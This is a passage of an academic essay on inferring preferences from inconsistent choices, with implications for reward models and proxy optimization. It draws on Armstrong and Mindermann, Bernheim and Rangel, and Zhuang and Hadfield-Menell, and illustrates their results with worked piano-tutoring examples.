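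This helps explain how a proxy can miss a preference under every elicitation procedure. The piano student who was too proud to ask for honest criticism would choose flattery however anyone asked her. But if she keeps recordings of her mistakes and leaves every teacher who only praises her, an interpreter has good grounds for saying that she prefers honesty. If nothing she did or would do suggested that preference, an interpretationist would doubt that she had it.

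An interpretation also extends to things a person has never considered. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that we can predict that people would want to avoid a catastrophe nobody has ever faced, because it would harm things they care about more fundamentally.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and ways of choosing

The interpretation of the learner assumed that praise distorts her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour can't establish such an assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what she wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner p contains all her rationality and all her biases. It turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies what she does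 in every situation. If her actual policy is π, a pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour when p(R) = π.

Suppose the learner picks the drill sheet when she is rested and the pep talk when she is tired. At least five pairs produce exactly this behaviour:

| Pair | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Drills | Picks what she wants when rested and the opposite when tired |
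| (−p, −R) | Pep talks | Picks the opposite of what she wants when rested and what she wants when tired |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Picks drills when rested and pep talks when tired, whatever she wants |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what she does | Always picks what she most wants |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid exactly what she does | Always picks what she least wants |

The reversed pair in the second row works for any person. Define the planner −p as the one that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then:

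(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The third row uses a planner, p_π, that ignores the reward function and always returns π. We could therefore replace the 0 with any reward function, so her behaviour is compatible with every possible set of wants. In the fourth row, R_π gives 1 to the action she takes in each situation and 0 to every other action, and the "greedy" planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The last row reverses both the planner and the reward function.

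Watching her for longer doesn't help, because π already includes what she would do in every situation. An AI can't solve the problem by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier proof that, whatever an AI does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Simplicity doesn't rule out the silly pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. A short program can take the simplest pair compatible with her behaviour, run its planner on its reward function to get π, turn π into R_π, and attach the greedy planner. If these steps take 200 bits, the greedy pair is at most 200 bits longer than the simplest pair. If it takes 50 bits to reverse a pair and the sensible interpretation of a person takes 10,000, its reversal takes between 9,950 and 10,050. We therefore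 can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants something or wants its opposite.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair had the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the silly ones, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a given person would pay for a given product.

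Reward models depend on such an assumption too. The Bradley-Terry formula includes a planner under which annotators are more likely to pick the answer with the higher score. If a developer reversed the sign in the formula, so that annotators were more likely to pick the answer with the lower score, training would turn every score into its negative and fit the data equally well. The comparisons therefore don't support one formula over the other. Developers use the standard one because they assume that people tend to pick what they like.

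### What remains open if people are rational

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Even if we assume that people choose rationally, apart from random variation, we may be unable to identify their rewards. Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews the problem.

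Suppose the learner can practise scales today, which makes her fluent tomorrow, or play songs, which doesn't. She practises scales. Here are two explanations, with rewards in arbitrary units:

| | Scales today | Songs today | Playing fluently tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales are a means | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Scales are fun | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In both cases, scales are worth 2 in total (−1 + 3, or 2 + 0) and songs are worth 1. The second row comes from the first by moving 3 points from the state of being fluent to the action that leads there. In general, one can choose any function h of the situation and replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in situation s with:

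r(s, a) + β × (expected h of the next situation) − h(s)

Here β, which is 1 in the example, is the weight she puts on the next period relative to this one. Her behaviour is the same whatever h is. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that behaviour identifies a reward function only up to such a change. Researchers often get a single answer by adding a condition, for instance that one action in each situation has a known reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes this as picking one reward function from a class that all imply the same behaviour. If the condition is false, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but gets the rewards wrong.

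The mistake matters when circumstances change. Suppose the learner hurts her hand and knows that scales won't make her fluent. She will switch to songs if scales were a means, since they are now worth −1, but she will carry on if scales are fun, since they are still worth 2. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify her rewards up to a constant. This doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because the proof assumes she is rational, and the reversed pair predicts her behaviour in both environments.

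The less an observer assumes about a person's rationality, the less her behaviour reveals about her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what to do, and whose average shortfall from the best choice tends to zero. In general, her behaviour reveals only her preferred action in each situation, not how she ranks the others. If she makes mistakes in proportion to how little she loses by them, an observer can infer more. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from rewards to beliefs, since an observer may also be unsure how the learner thinks her actions affect the world.

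Some researchers therefore aim for less than recovering the true reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour as the true one, though even this can be impossible if the players have been observed using only one pair of strategies.

### Normative assumptions and shared models

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an interpreter needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Steiner similarly claims that we can't extract someone's values without first deciding how to interpret her. Davidson and Lewis could accept this, since neither relies on fit and simplicity alone. Rationalization rules out reading a person as always picking what she least wants. Charity is needed to rule out R_π, under which she wants to do exactly what she does and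 so has a separate wish for each spelling mistake she makes in her life.

To tell biases from preferences, Armstrong suggests a more specific assumption in *Anchoring vs Taste*. A man values a chocolate bar at £3 if it has nuts and £1 if it doesn't. He also values a bar at £3 or £1 depending on whether someone in a film he has just seen pays £100 or a penny for chocolate. The two effects look the same from outside. But suppose one part of his mind works out what the question is, and another part answers it. The first part passes on whether the bar has nuts but not what happened in the film, which affects the answer anyway. Armstrong assumes that only the things passed on express a preference, so the nuts are a matter of taste and the film causes a bias.

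He also describes a second agent who behaves the same way but has the opposite wiring, so that the film expresses a preference and the nuts cause a bias. An observer couldn't tell the two agents apart from behaviour alone, but Lewis's interpreter could, because he knows the physical facts about Karl's brain as well as his movements. He would still have to work out which brain processes represent the nuts and which represent the film.

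Assumptions can also come from the way people already understand one another. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong points out that nearly everyone would conclude that a man who turns red, shouts and punches them is angry. People also apply similar models to themselves. Lewis came to think he had stated his problem too individualistically, and in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) he adds that others of Karl's kind matter too. If most learners who complain about pep talks turn out to want exercises, that is a reason to interpret this learner the same way.

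Shared models easily rule out the interpretation that someone wants the opposite of everything she pursues, but they help less with fine distinctions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

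### Interpretations that tie

Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret Ella's behaviour. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in outline but differ in detail, and sometimes lead to different predictions. Each treats his own failed predictions as noise. If both are right about equally often, and neither can find a pattern in his failures that would let him improve, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which account describes what Ella really believes and wants.

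Davidson was less troubled by such cases. He compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett objected that Brown and Jones can disagree about something as important as whether Ella will kill herself. Lewis allowed that several interpretations might be equally good compromises when none satisfies every principle, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But if someone proved that two different interpretations satisfied every principle perfectly, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles.

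A proxy can still be wrong wherever the tied interpretations agree, as Brown and Jones might about Ella's dislike of oysters.

Some theorists explain behaviour without treating preferences as causes. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes people as completing patterns learned from their society, with no underlying utility function, and argues that Occam's razor favours this account because it explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives reason to be wary of that argument, since simplicity also favours the pair on which a person wants nothing. Dennett's view doesn't require people to have a utility function in their heads either. If describing someone as wanting exercises is a compact way to predict what she does, the preference is real enough, whatever produces the behaviour.

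### Context effects as something to interpret

For the same reason, constructed preferences pose no special threat to interpretationism, as long as a person's answers form a pattern. The pattern can include the effect of the question. For instance, the contingent weighting model can summarize many choices between gambles, and many prices put on them, with one weight on money for choosing and another for pricing.

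It is hard to decide how much of the pattern is preference. *Three anchorings* compares three things that might change what someone will pay for chocolate: a social security number, a rude seller and the taste. The number's effect looks like a bias and the taste's effect like a preference, but people may well disagree about the seller's. *Bloodhounds and Bulldogs* (2023) gives a reason to count the number's effect as a bias. Numbers in a question are usually informative, and our minds may respond to them automatically even when we know that a particular one is irrelevant. On that reading, the number interferes with a person's judgement of what the chocolate is worth without changing how much she wants it.

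The tired learner is more like the case of the rude seller. She may always want drills but give in to flattery when tired, or always want encouragement but feel obliged to choose drills when rested. Or she may want drills when rested and encouragement when tired. This last interpretation is R_π in this small example, and it is reasonable. How she responds to the effect of tiredness on her choices is further evidence. If she saves drill sheets in the morning so that she won't pick a pep talk at night, the first interpretation is probably the best.

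The same approach applies to an annotator's conflicting verdicts on the dense plan and the encouraging answer. Suppose she rates the encouraging answer higher when she sees each alone, but prefers the plan when she compares them. If she regularly asks to see a second answer before rating the first, she seems to regard her separate ratings as uninformed, so a reward model trained on them probably misses what she prefers. If she never asks, and shrugs when the developer points out the conflict, the two interpretations may fit her behaviour equally well. An interpretationist can then say that neither verdict was distorted, while someone who believes in latent preferences would still have to say which one was.

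## Judging welfare from inconsistent choices

Economists who advise governments also have to decide what is better for people whose choices conflict, and they usually know far less about those people than an interpreter would. Their standard method is to judge a policy better for someone if it gives her something she would choose over what she has now. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe two possible justifications for this method. Her choices may reveal her true objectives, or they may deserve respect simply because they are hers. Bernheim and Rangel take the second view, so they don't need to find a true preference behind conflicting choices. They keep the comparisons on which her choices agree and leave the rest undecided.

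### Choices that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is a frame, such as the wording, the default option, an anchor or the time of choosing. The frame may affect what a person chooses, but it is irrelevant to judging the outcome.

Bernheim and Rangel distinguish a frame from a feature of the options by imagining that somebody else makes the decision. If a planner chooses a red or green car for a man, the colour still matters to the man. But if he picks the red car only when he sees it first, the order is part of his act of choosing, and it is no longer present when the planner chooses for him. This test suits reward models because a developer uses an annotator's judgement to decide what another person will read.

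An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y from any set that contains both options, whatever the frame.

Suppose an annotator chooses among a, b and c. In frame 1 she follows the order a, b, c, and in frame 2 she follows the order b, a, c:

| Options on show | Choice in frame 1 | Choice in frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | b |
| a and c | a | a |
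| b and c | b | b |
| a, b and c | a | b |

She never chooses c when a or b is available, so a P* c and b P* c. Her choice between a and b depends on the frame, so P* doesn't rank them. A proxy that selects c from the three therefore fails, but one that selects either a or b doesn't. In the piano example, a and b could be the dense plan (A) and the encouraging answer (B), and c the curt, vague answer (D).

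P* can't contain a cycle. Suppose x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and we offer her all three options. Then x rules out y, y rules out z, and z rules out x, so she can't choose any of them. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that she chooses something from every finite set of options, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for cycles of any length.

The argument depends on knowing what the car buyer would choose from all three options. She chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. If she picks X when she sees all three, then she has chosen X with Z available, so Z no longer ranks above X. That leaves X P* Y and Y P* Z, with X and Z unranked. Without the choice from all three, P* would be circular. Annotators usually compare only two answers at a time, so a developer who applied this criterion to their comparisons could get a circular ranking.

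P* also ranks as many pairs as any criterion can without overruling a choice. If another criterion ranks x above y and P* doesn't, then she chooses y from some set that contains x, and the other criterion implies that she should have chosen differently.

Bernheim and Rangel apply their criterion to the kind of anchoring that Ariely and colleagues reported. Suppose a person wants at least 49 cents to hear 45 seconds of the unpleasant sound after a 10-cent anchor, and at least 73 cents after a 50-cent anchor. If these are the only frames, a proxy errs by accepting 30 cents on her behalf or refusing 90 cents, but it can accept or refuse 60 cents without error. As the two prices get closer, fewer offers fall between them. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their criterion approaches the standard one as people's inconsistencies shrink.

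### Which choices to discard

Adding a frame can remove comparisons from the ranking but never add any. If the annotator followed the order c, a, b in a third frame, no pair would remain ranked. Random slips have the same effect. If she picks a over c 99% of the time, the chance that she does so in every one of 500 choices between them is below 1%, so a and c would almost certainly end up unranked.

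An incomplete ranking also gives a developer a lot of freedom. Suppose encouraging answers keep learners subscribed for longer, and a reward model scores the more encouraging answer higher in every unranked pair. The model makes no error by this standard, but its scores resemble the choices of Steiner's AI, which settled every moral tie in favour of paperclips.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that people's choices across every conceivable situation might conflict too often to be much use as a guide. Their main remedy is to discard choices in which the person misunderstood her options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road, although the traffic comes from the right. If a visitor then steps in front of a car, her choice doesn't show that she wanted to. They define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices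 in situations that aren't suspect. They would identify suspect situations using evidence about what people noticed and understood, including findings from psychology and neuroscience.

This works for an annotator who judged an answer without noticing its second page. It is less clear what to do when she rates the encouraging answer on its own and doesn't realize how much it leaves out. One developer might say she misunderstood what she was rating, discard the separate ratings, and rank A above B. Another might say she understood the answer and only lacked something to compare it with. The choices don't show who is right, so the developers still have to judge which elicitation procedures count.

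The same problem arises when people change their minds over time. In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira describes the view that only choices made after deliberation are reliable guides to welfare. On most versions of this view, a woman who picks an apple in advance but a different snack at the last moment is better off with the apple. Bernheim and Rangel note that one could equally trust the later choice, because people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.

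Bernheim and Rangel argue that if we ask a person which of her conflicting choices to respect, her answer is just another choice, made in its own frame. Adding that answer to the evidence can't help us rank any more pairs of options unless we also discard the choice she rejected, which assumes that choices about choices have special authority. If they do, a further choice about her answer would seem to have even more.

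### One ordering behind the conflict

Other economists assume that each person does have an ordering and try to recover it. Rubinstein and Salant (2012) do this by modelling how frames distort it. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, describe such methods as specifying how any given preference leads to behaviour, then working backwards from the behaviour to the preference.

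For example, suppose a frame can at most swap two neighbouring options. Then only the orderings a, b, c and b, a, c could produce the annotator's choices in both frames, so c must come last. If we also assume that only one frame distorts her choices, a ranks above b if it is frame 2, and b ranks above a if it is frame 1. Both models fit her choices perfectly. Goldin and Reck object that conclusions often depend on a choice between models that we can hardly distinguish from behavioural data. Armstrong and Mindermann found much the same difficulty with planners and rewards.

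Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the ordering closest to the choices. For each choice, they count how many of the available options a candidate ordering places above the one the person took. They call these swaps, because each of those options would have to change places with the chosen one for the choice to fit. The best ordering has the fewest swaps in total. Suppose someone makes 100 choices:

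| Available options | Choice | Times |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | x | 45 |
| y and z | y | 45 |
| x, y and z | y | 5 |
| x and z | z | 5 |

The ordering x, y, z needs ten swaps, one for each choice in the last two rows. Every other ordering puts y above x or z above y, so it needs at least 45 swaps. Apesteguia and Ballester's method therefore ranks x above z. Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks z above x, because she never chose x when z was available.

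Which is more plausible depends on why she chose z. If she chose z by mistake all five times, the 90 choices in the first two rows are better evidence. If she would choose z over x every time, it seems odd to say that x is better for her.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method recovers a person's true ordering if, across all the sets that contain any two options, she chooses the better one more often than the worse. This condition holds if she makes random errors in valuing the options or occasionally picks the wrong one by accident, but it can fail if she tends to overlook good options. Lu and Netzer extend the method to consumers with infinitely many options, and also find that the required condition holds in some models of imperfect choice but not in others.

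Frames cause trouble because they produce systematic errors. Suppose an annotator compares a and b 100 times, choosing a in frame 1 and b in frame 2. If 60 of the comparisons happen in frame 1, the ordering nearest to these choices puts a first, and if 60 happen in frame 2, it puts b first. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons would do the same, so its ranking would depend on how often the developer used each frame.

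Goldin and Reck start from people whose choices don't vary with the frame. Suppose an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data. When customers have to opt in, 40% give permission, and when they have to opt out, 65% do. The company assigns customers to the two policies at random, so the groups are alike, and we assume that making an option the default never causes anyone to switch away from it. Then the 40% who would opt in would also give permission under the opt-out policy, and the 35% who would opt out would also refuse under the opt-in policy. So the company can infer that 75% of customers are consistent and that 53% of those (40 out of 75) prefer to give permission, even though it sees each customer under only one policy.

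The other 25% follow the default. Without further assumptions about them, the share of all customers who prefer to give permission could be from 40% to 65%. If some customers do the opposite of the default, the range widens to between 5% and 100%.

To infer what inconsistent people prefer, one could assume that they want the same things as consistent people of similar age, income and so on. That may be wrong, since people with little at stake have less reason to change a default. Another method is to vary how easily a frame sways people, for instance by making some of them memorize a ten-digit number before they choose. In data on company pension plans, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling, so the consistent employees weren't representative.

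They also note that someone who thinks inconsistent people have no preference worth counting can limit the analysis to consistent people. This fits the view that people construct their answers, but consistency in two frames doesn't rule out construction or error, since someone who falls for flattery in both frames will look consistent.

### The rational agent inside the person

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this "preference purification". They argue that it implicitly divides a person into a rational agent and a psychological shell that traps it. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts them before they affect her behaviour. They find this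 model psychologically implausible.

A man in a cafeteria might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect knowledge of nutrition, a perfect memory and unlimited time to think, he might still find both appealing and choose whichever is in front. Better reasoning would give him a preference independent of the display only if his desires already favoured one of them.

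The critique applies to any method that assigns a preference ordering to everyone, including people whose choices change with the frame. It is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's relation, which doesn't require choices to come from such an ordering. They also count a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options, so by their definition the man at the counter hasn't made one.

Hausman questioned the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence for them. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied by clarifying which approach they were criticizing, and acknowledged that Hausman doesn't fully endorse it.

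Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, a purified preference is the one that best fits her other desires and beliefs, so purification doesn't require an inner agent who reasons perfectly. If the man at the counter wants to eat less sugar and usually regrets the cake, fruit fits his other attitudes better. The account doesn't settle which he prefers if cake and fruit fit equally well. It also has trouble if the frame changes his other attitudes, as a year of using an encouraging chatbot might change how much a learner values encouragement.

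Fumagalli (2025) also answers the objection about inner agents in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. The paper more broadly defends the view that people are better off when they get what they would prefer if they were informed.

Another response is that conflicting choices may involve no mistake. A post on an LSE blog argues that basic desires, such as those for health or tasty food, are vague, and that there may be several permissible ways to trade them off. We should presume that none of the conflicting choices is mistaken unless we have specific evidence of a mistake, such as a false belief. In the piano example, if any weight on thoroughness between 0.4 and 0.6 is permissible for the annotator, they can reasonably choose A or B, but not D. This gives the same ranking as Bernheim and Rangel's approach and explains why A and B remain unranked.

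### Opportunity in place of welfare

In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden proposes to value people's opportunities to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be, rather than judge their welfare by their preferences. He describes a responsible person as one who treats her past, present and future actions as her own, even those she now wishes were different. On this view, an economist doesn't need to correct the choices of the man who takes cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday. A cafeteria that sells both gives him more opportunity than one that sells only fruit.

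Thoma (2020) considers Sugden's critique of purification powerful. But Sugden's alternative offers little guidance on an addict who wants to stop, or on a shop that uses scent to change what its customers want. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, think that ruling out error in such cases is too strong.

They also argue that economists have to be open about their own values, because inconsistent choices force a decision. If a person's choices change with the context, it can't be true both that what is good for her is the same in every context and that each of her choices shows what is good for her.

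Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a weaker principle, consumer autonomy, under which we can defer to a person's choice only if she knows about every irrelevant feature of the situation that influenced it. Knowing isn't always enough, since an addict may know what triggers the craving and still wish it didn't.

A developer could apply this by telling the annotator that side-by-side comparison makes thorough answers look better, and then asking her again. If she still picks the dense plan, the developer has more reason to rely on her comparison. But the warning also frames her choice and might lead her to overcorrect.

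### The piano answers under each criterion

Suppose annotators tend to prefer the dense plan (A) when they compare the answers and the encouraging one (B) when they rate them separately, and a reward model ranks B above A. The criteria disagree about when this is an error:

| Criterion | When ranking B above A is an error |
|---|---|
| Unambiguous choice | Only if the developer has grounds to discard every judgement that favours B |
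| Model of distortion | If the model implies that separate rating distorts an ordering with A on top |
| Nearest ordering | If A comes first in the ordering that needs the fewest swaps |
| Consistent choosers | If most people who give the same answer under both procedures prefer A |
| Coherence with other attitudes | If preferring A fits better with what the annotator otherwise wants and believes |
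| Consumer autonomy | If people favour B only because of an influence they don't know about or don't accept |
| Opportunity | Never in itself, but it matters if learners can't get A when they want it |

The size of the score gap in a reward model can also be wrong. Suppose a developer assigns annotators to the two procedures at random, and 70% favour A in comparisons but only 45% do in separate ratings. If comparing answers never pushes anyone towards B, then 45% favour A and 30% favour B under both procedures. Among these consistent annotators, 60% prefer A, which gives A a lead of ln(60/40), or about 0.4, under the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model that matched the comparisons would give A a lead of about 0.85, while one that matched the ratings would put B ahead by 0.2.

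If everyone prefers A and B to the curt answer (D) under both procedures, ranking D first is an error by all these criteria except Sugden's. Under his criterion, that ranking does no harm as long as learners can still get the dense plan or the encouraging answer by asking.

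## How much of an ordering a proxy needs in order to fail

Annotators can compare the curt piano answer (D) with the other two, but optimization can produce answers unlike any they have compared. Whether the result is worse than the starting point may depend on how people weigh one quality against another, and those weights may change with the elicitation procedure.

### A proxy that leaves something out

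Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a state of the world by a list of numbers, one for each feature that a person cares about. She wants more of every feature, but resources are limited. For a state s with features s₁ to sₙ:

- True utility u(s) rises with every feature.
- The cost c(s) also rises with every feature, and nobody can bring about a state unless c(s) ≤ 0.
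- Each feature i has a lower bound bᵢ.
- The proxy rises with some of the features and ignores the others.

The feasible states, S, are those that satisfy both the cost limit and the lower bounds.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four features, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the four features start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and none can go below zero. Maximizing the proxy raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero,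 so the total falls to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. If an omitted feature were above its lower bound, reducing it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy's score. Spending those resources on a feature the proxy counts would raise the score, so the original state would not have maximized the proxy.

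This proof doesn't use true utility, so it holds whether or not anybody has a settled preference. Preferences matter only for deciding whether the final state is bad. Neth compares three conditions under which the final state is bad, and they require different amounts of information about true utility.

### Compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls Compactness:

For every number r, the set {s : u(s) ≥ r and c(s) ≤ 0} is compact.

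A set is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The set in the Compactness condition ignores the lower bounds. Roughly, the condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction eventually takes too many resources or makes true utility fall below r. If Compactness holds, then for any r, maximizing the proxy eventually pushes true utility down to r or below, as long as an omitted feature can fall far enough.

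Compactness fails when a trade-off is always worth making. Suppose x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit moved from x to y raises true utility by 1, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes true utility.

Neth objects that the condition doesn't guarantee any harm in a given case, since the lower bounds may stop the omitted features before much damage is done. Neth also objects that it excludes every utility function with a minimum, although a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. For instance, replacing a utility of x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) keeps all states in the same order, but the new function always lies between 0 and 1, so compactness no longer holds.

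So Compactness needs more than an ordering. Neth proves that it still holds after any positive affine transformation of the values, the usual standard for utility in decision theory. It also holds after some other transformations, such as cubing every value, so the distances between values don't seem to matter. It depends instead on the values having no lower bound, which an ordering alone can't establish.

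### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions that require less. Minimal Balance says that the best feasible states all keep at least some of an omitted feature:

For every s in S that maximizes u, there is an omitted feature k with sₖ > bₖ.

Since maximizing the proxy reduces every omitted feature to its lower bound, it can't reach any of these best states. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, so the ranking of the other states could be reversed or missing.

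But missing the best state is compatible with improving on the current one. Actual Balance compares the result with the starting state, s⁰. It says that the starting state has more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and is better than every feasible state that has only the minimum:

There is an omitted feature k with s⁰ₖ > bₖ, and u(s⁰) > u(s) for every s in S with sₖ = bₖ.

If this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Neth's example is an academic department that maximizes its number of publications. The department may gain by publishing more papers that are slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all.

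Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states, which Neth notes can be incomplete. The starting state has to rank above every state in which feature k is at its minimum, but those states needn't be ranked against one another.

An incomplete ordering may have no state that is at least as good as all the others. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) reports Amartya Sen's view that one can still maximize by choosing an option not known to be worse than any other. If we define "best" this way, Actual Balance still implies Minimal Balance. A state with the minimum of feature k can't be among the best, because the starting state ranks above it.

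Other models of Goodhart's law require more than an ordering. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy and examines the goal's average value as the proxy rises. Both the discrepancy and the average require meaningful numbers. Measuring the size of a loss requires them too. Neth defines one measure of loss as u(s⁰) − u(s*), where s* is the state that maximizes the proxy. A developer would need such a number to decide whether avoiding the loss is worth the effort of studying people's values more closely, but not to know that there is a loss.

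### An unsettled weight

Neth considers a case with two nonnegative features, x and y, that compete for resources, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. Maximizing the proxy from (3, 3) leads to about (4.25, 0), since 2^4.25 is about 19 and 2⁰ is 1. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25, and Actual Balance holds. Starting from (2, 2) leads to the same state, but true utility rises from 4 to 4.25 and Actual Balance fails. Minimal Balance still holds because true utility is highest at about (3.32, 3.32).

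The example fixes the weights of the two features. The rest of this section lets them vary, using calculations that are not in Neth's paper. Let x be the thoroughness of a chatbot's piano advice and y how encouraging it is, and suppose the two compete for the learner's limited attention. Let true utility be wx + (1 − w)y, where w is the weight on thoroughness. Suppose w is higher when annotators compare answers than when they rate them separately.

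The starting state, (3, 3), is worth 3 whatever w is, because 3w + 3(1 − w) = 3. The final state is worth about 4.25w, so it is worse than the starting state whenever w is below 3/4.25, or about 0.71.

If the elicitation procedure can move w anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, maximizing the proxy makes things worse under every procedure. We can say this without deciding which procedure is right, just as Bernheim and Rangel rank options only where choices agree. If w can be as high as 0.9, the final state is better than the starting state under some procedures and worse under others, so we can't rank the two states without choosing a procedure.

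It also matters how far the optimization goes. Suppose the chatbot first becomes more thorough without becoming less encouraging, until it reaches the resource limit at about (3.58, 3). After that, it has to trade encouragement for thoroughness. The states along this path have the following values:

| State (x, y) | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
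| (3.58, 3) | 3.18 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 3.53 |
| (4, 2) | 2.60 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.80 |
| (4.17, 1) | 1.95 | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.85 |
| (4.25, 0) | 1.27 | 2.12 | 2.97 | 3.82 |

At (3.58, 3), everyone is better off than at the start. At (4, 2), someone with a weight of 0.3 is worse off and someone with a weight of 0.7 is better off. At (4.25, 0), both are worse off, although the person with a weight of 0.7 is only slightly so. Further optimization can therefore leave both people worse off even when, halfway along the path, the result depended on their weights.

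Even when w can be as high as 0.9, one can still criticize the final state. Moving from the final state to (4.17, 1) loses less than a tenth of a point of thoroughness and gains a whole point of encouragement, so everyone with w below about 0.93 would have preferred (4.17, 1), even though the proxy may have improved on the starting state. Minimal Balance holds for every w below 0.95, and above that the final state is the best one.

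### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth points out that a proxy could instead count every feature but weigh them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such "tradeoff proxies" in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They look at the feasible states where increasing any feature means reducing another. They prove that, when the features are bounded, there is a tradeoff proxy whose optimization eventually brings true utility down to r or less if and only if at least one of these states is worth r or less to people.

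In the piano example, these states form the curve from (0, 4.25) to (4.25, 0). Some proxy that rewards both thoroughness and encouragement therefore ends up with no encouragement. A simple one is vx + (1 − v)y with v = 0.96, which gives encouragement so little weight that trading the last of it for thoroughness still raises the score.

Suppose again that w can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A proxy with v = 0.5 ends at (3.32, 3.32), which is worth 3.32 to everyone, more than the starting state. A proxy with v = 0.8 ends at (4, 2). This is wrong about everyone, because a proxy with v = 0.7 ends at about (3.81, 2.58), which is better for every w in the range. But if v is between 0.3 and 0.7, the proxy ends at the best state for someone whose weight is v, so no other state is better under every weight, and the proxy makes at most a cross-procedure miss.

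Cross and colleagues also describe a proxy that fails even when people agree on very little. An AI controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do, but it values the fourth, which makes two trains crash, most highly. Knowing that the crash is the worst of the four is enough to tell that this is a disaster, even if people disagree completely about how to rank the other three.

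These results show that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say that estimating that likelihood would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce.

### Correcting the proxy along the way

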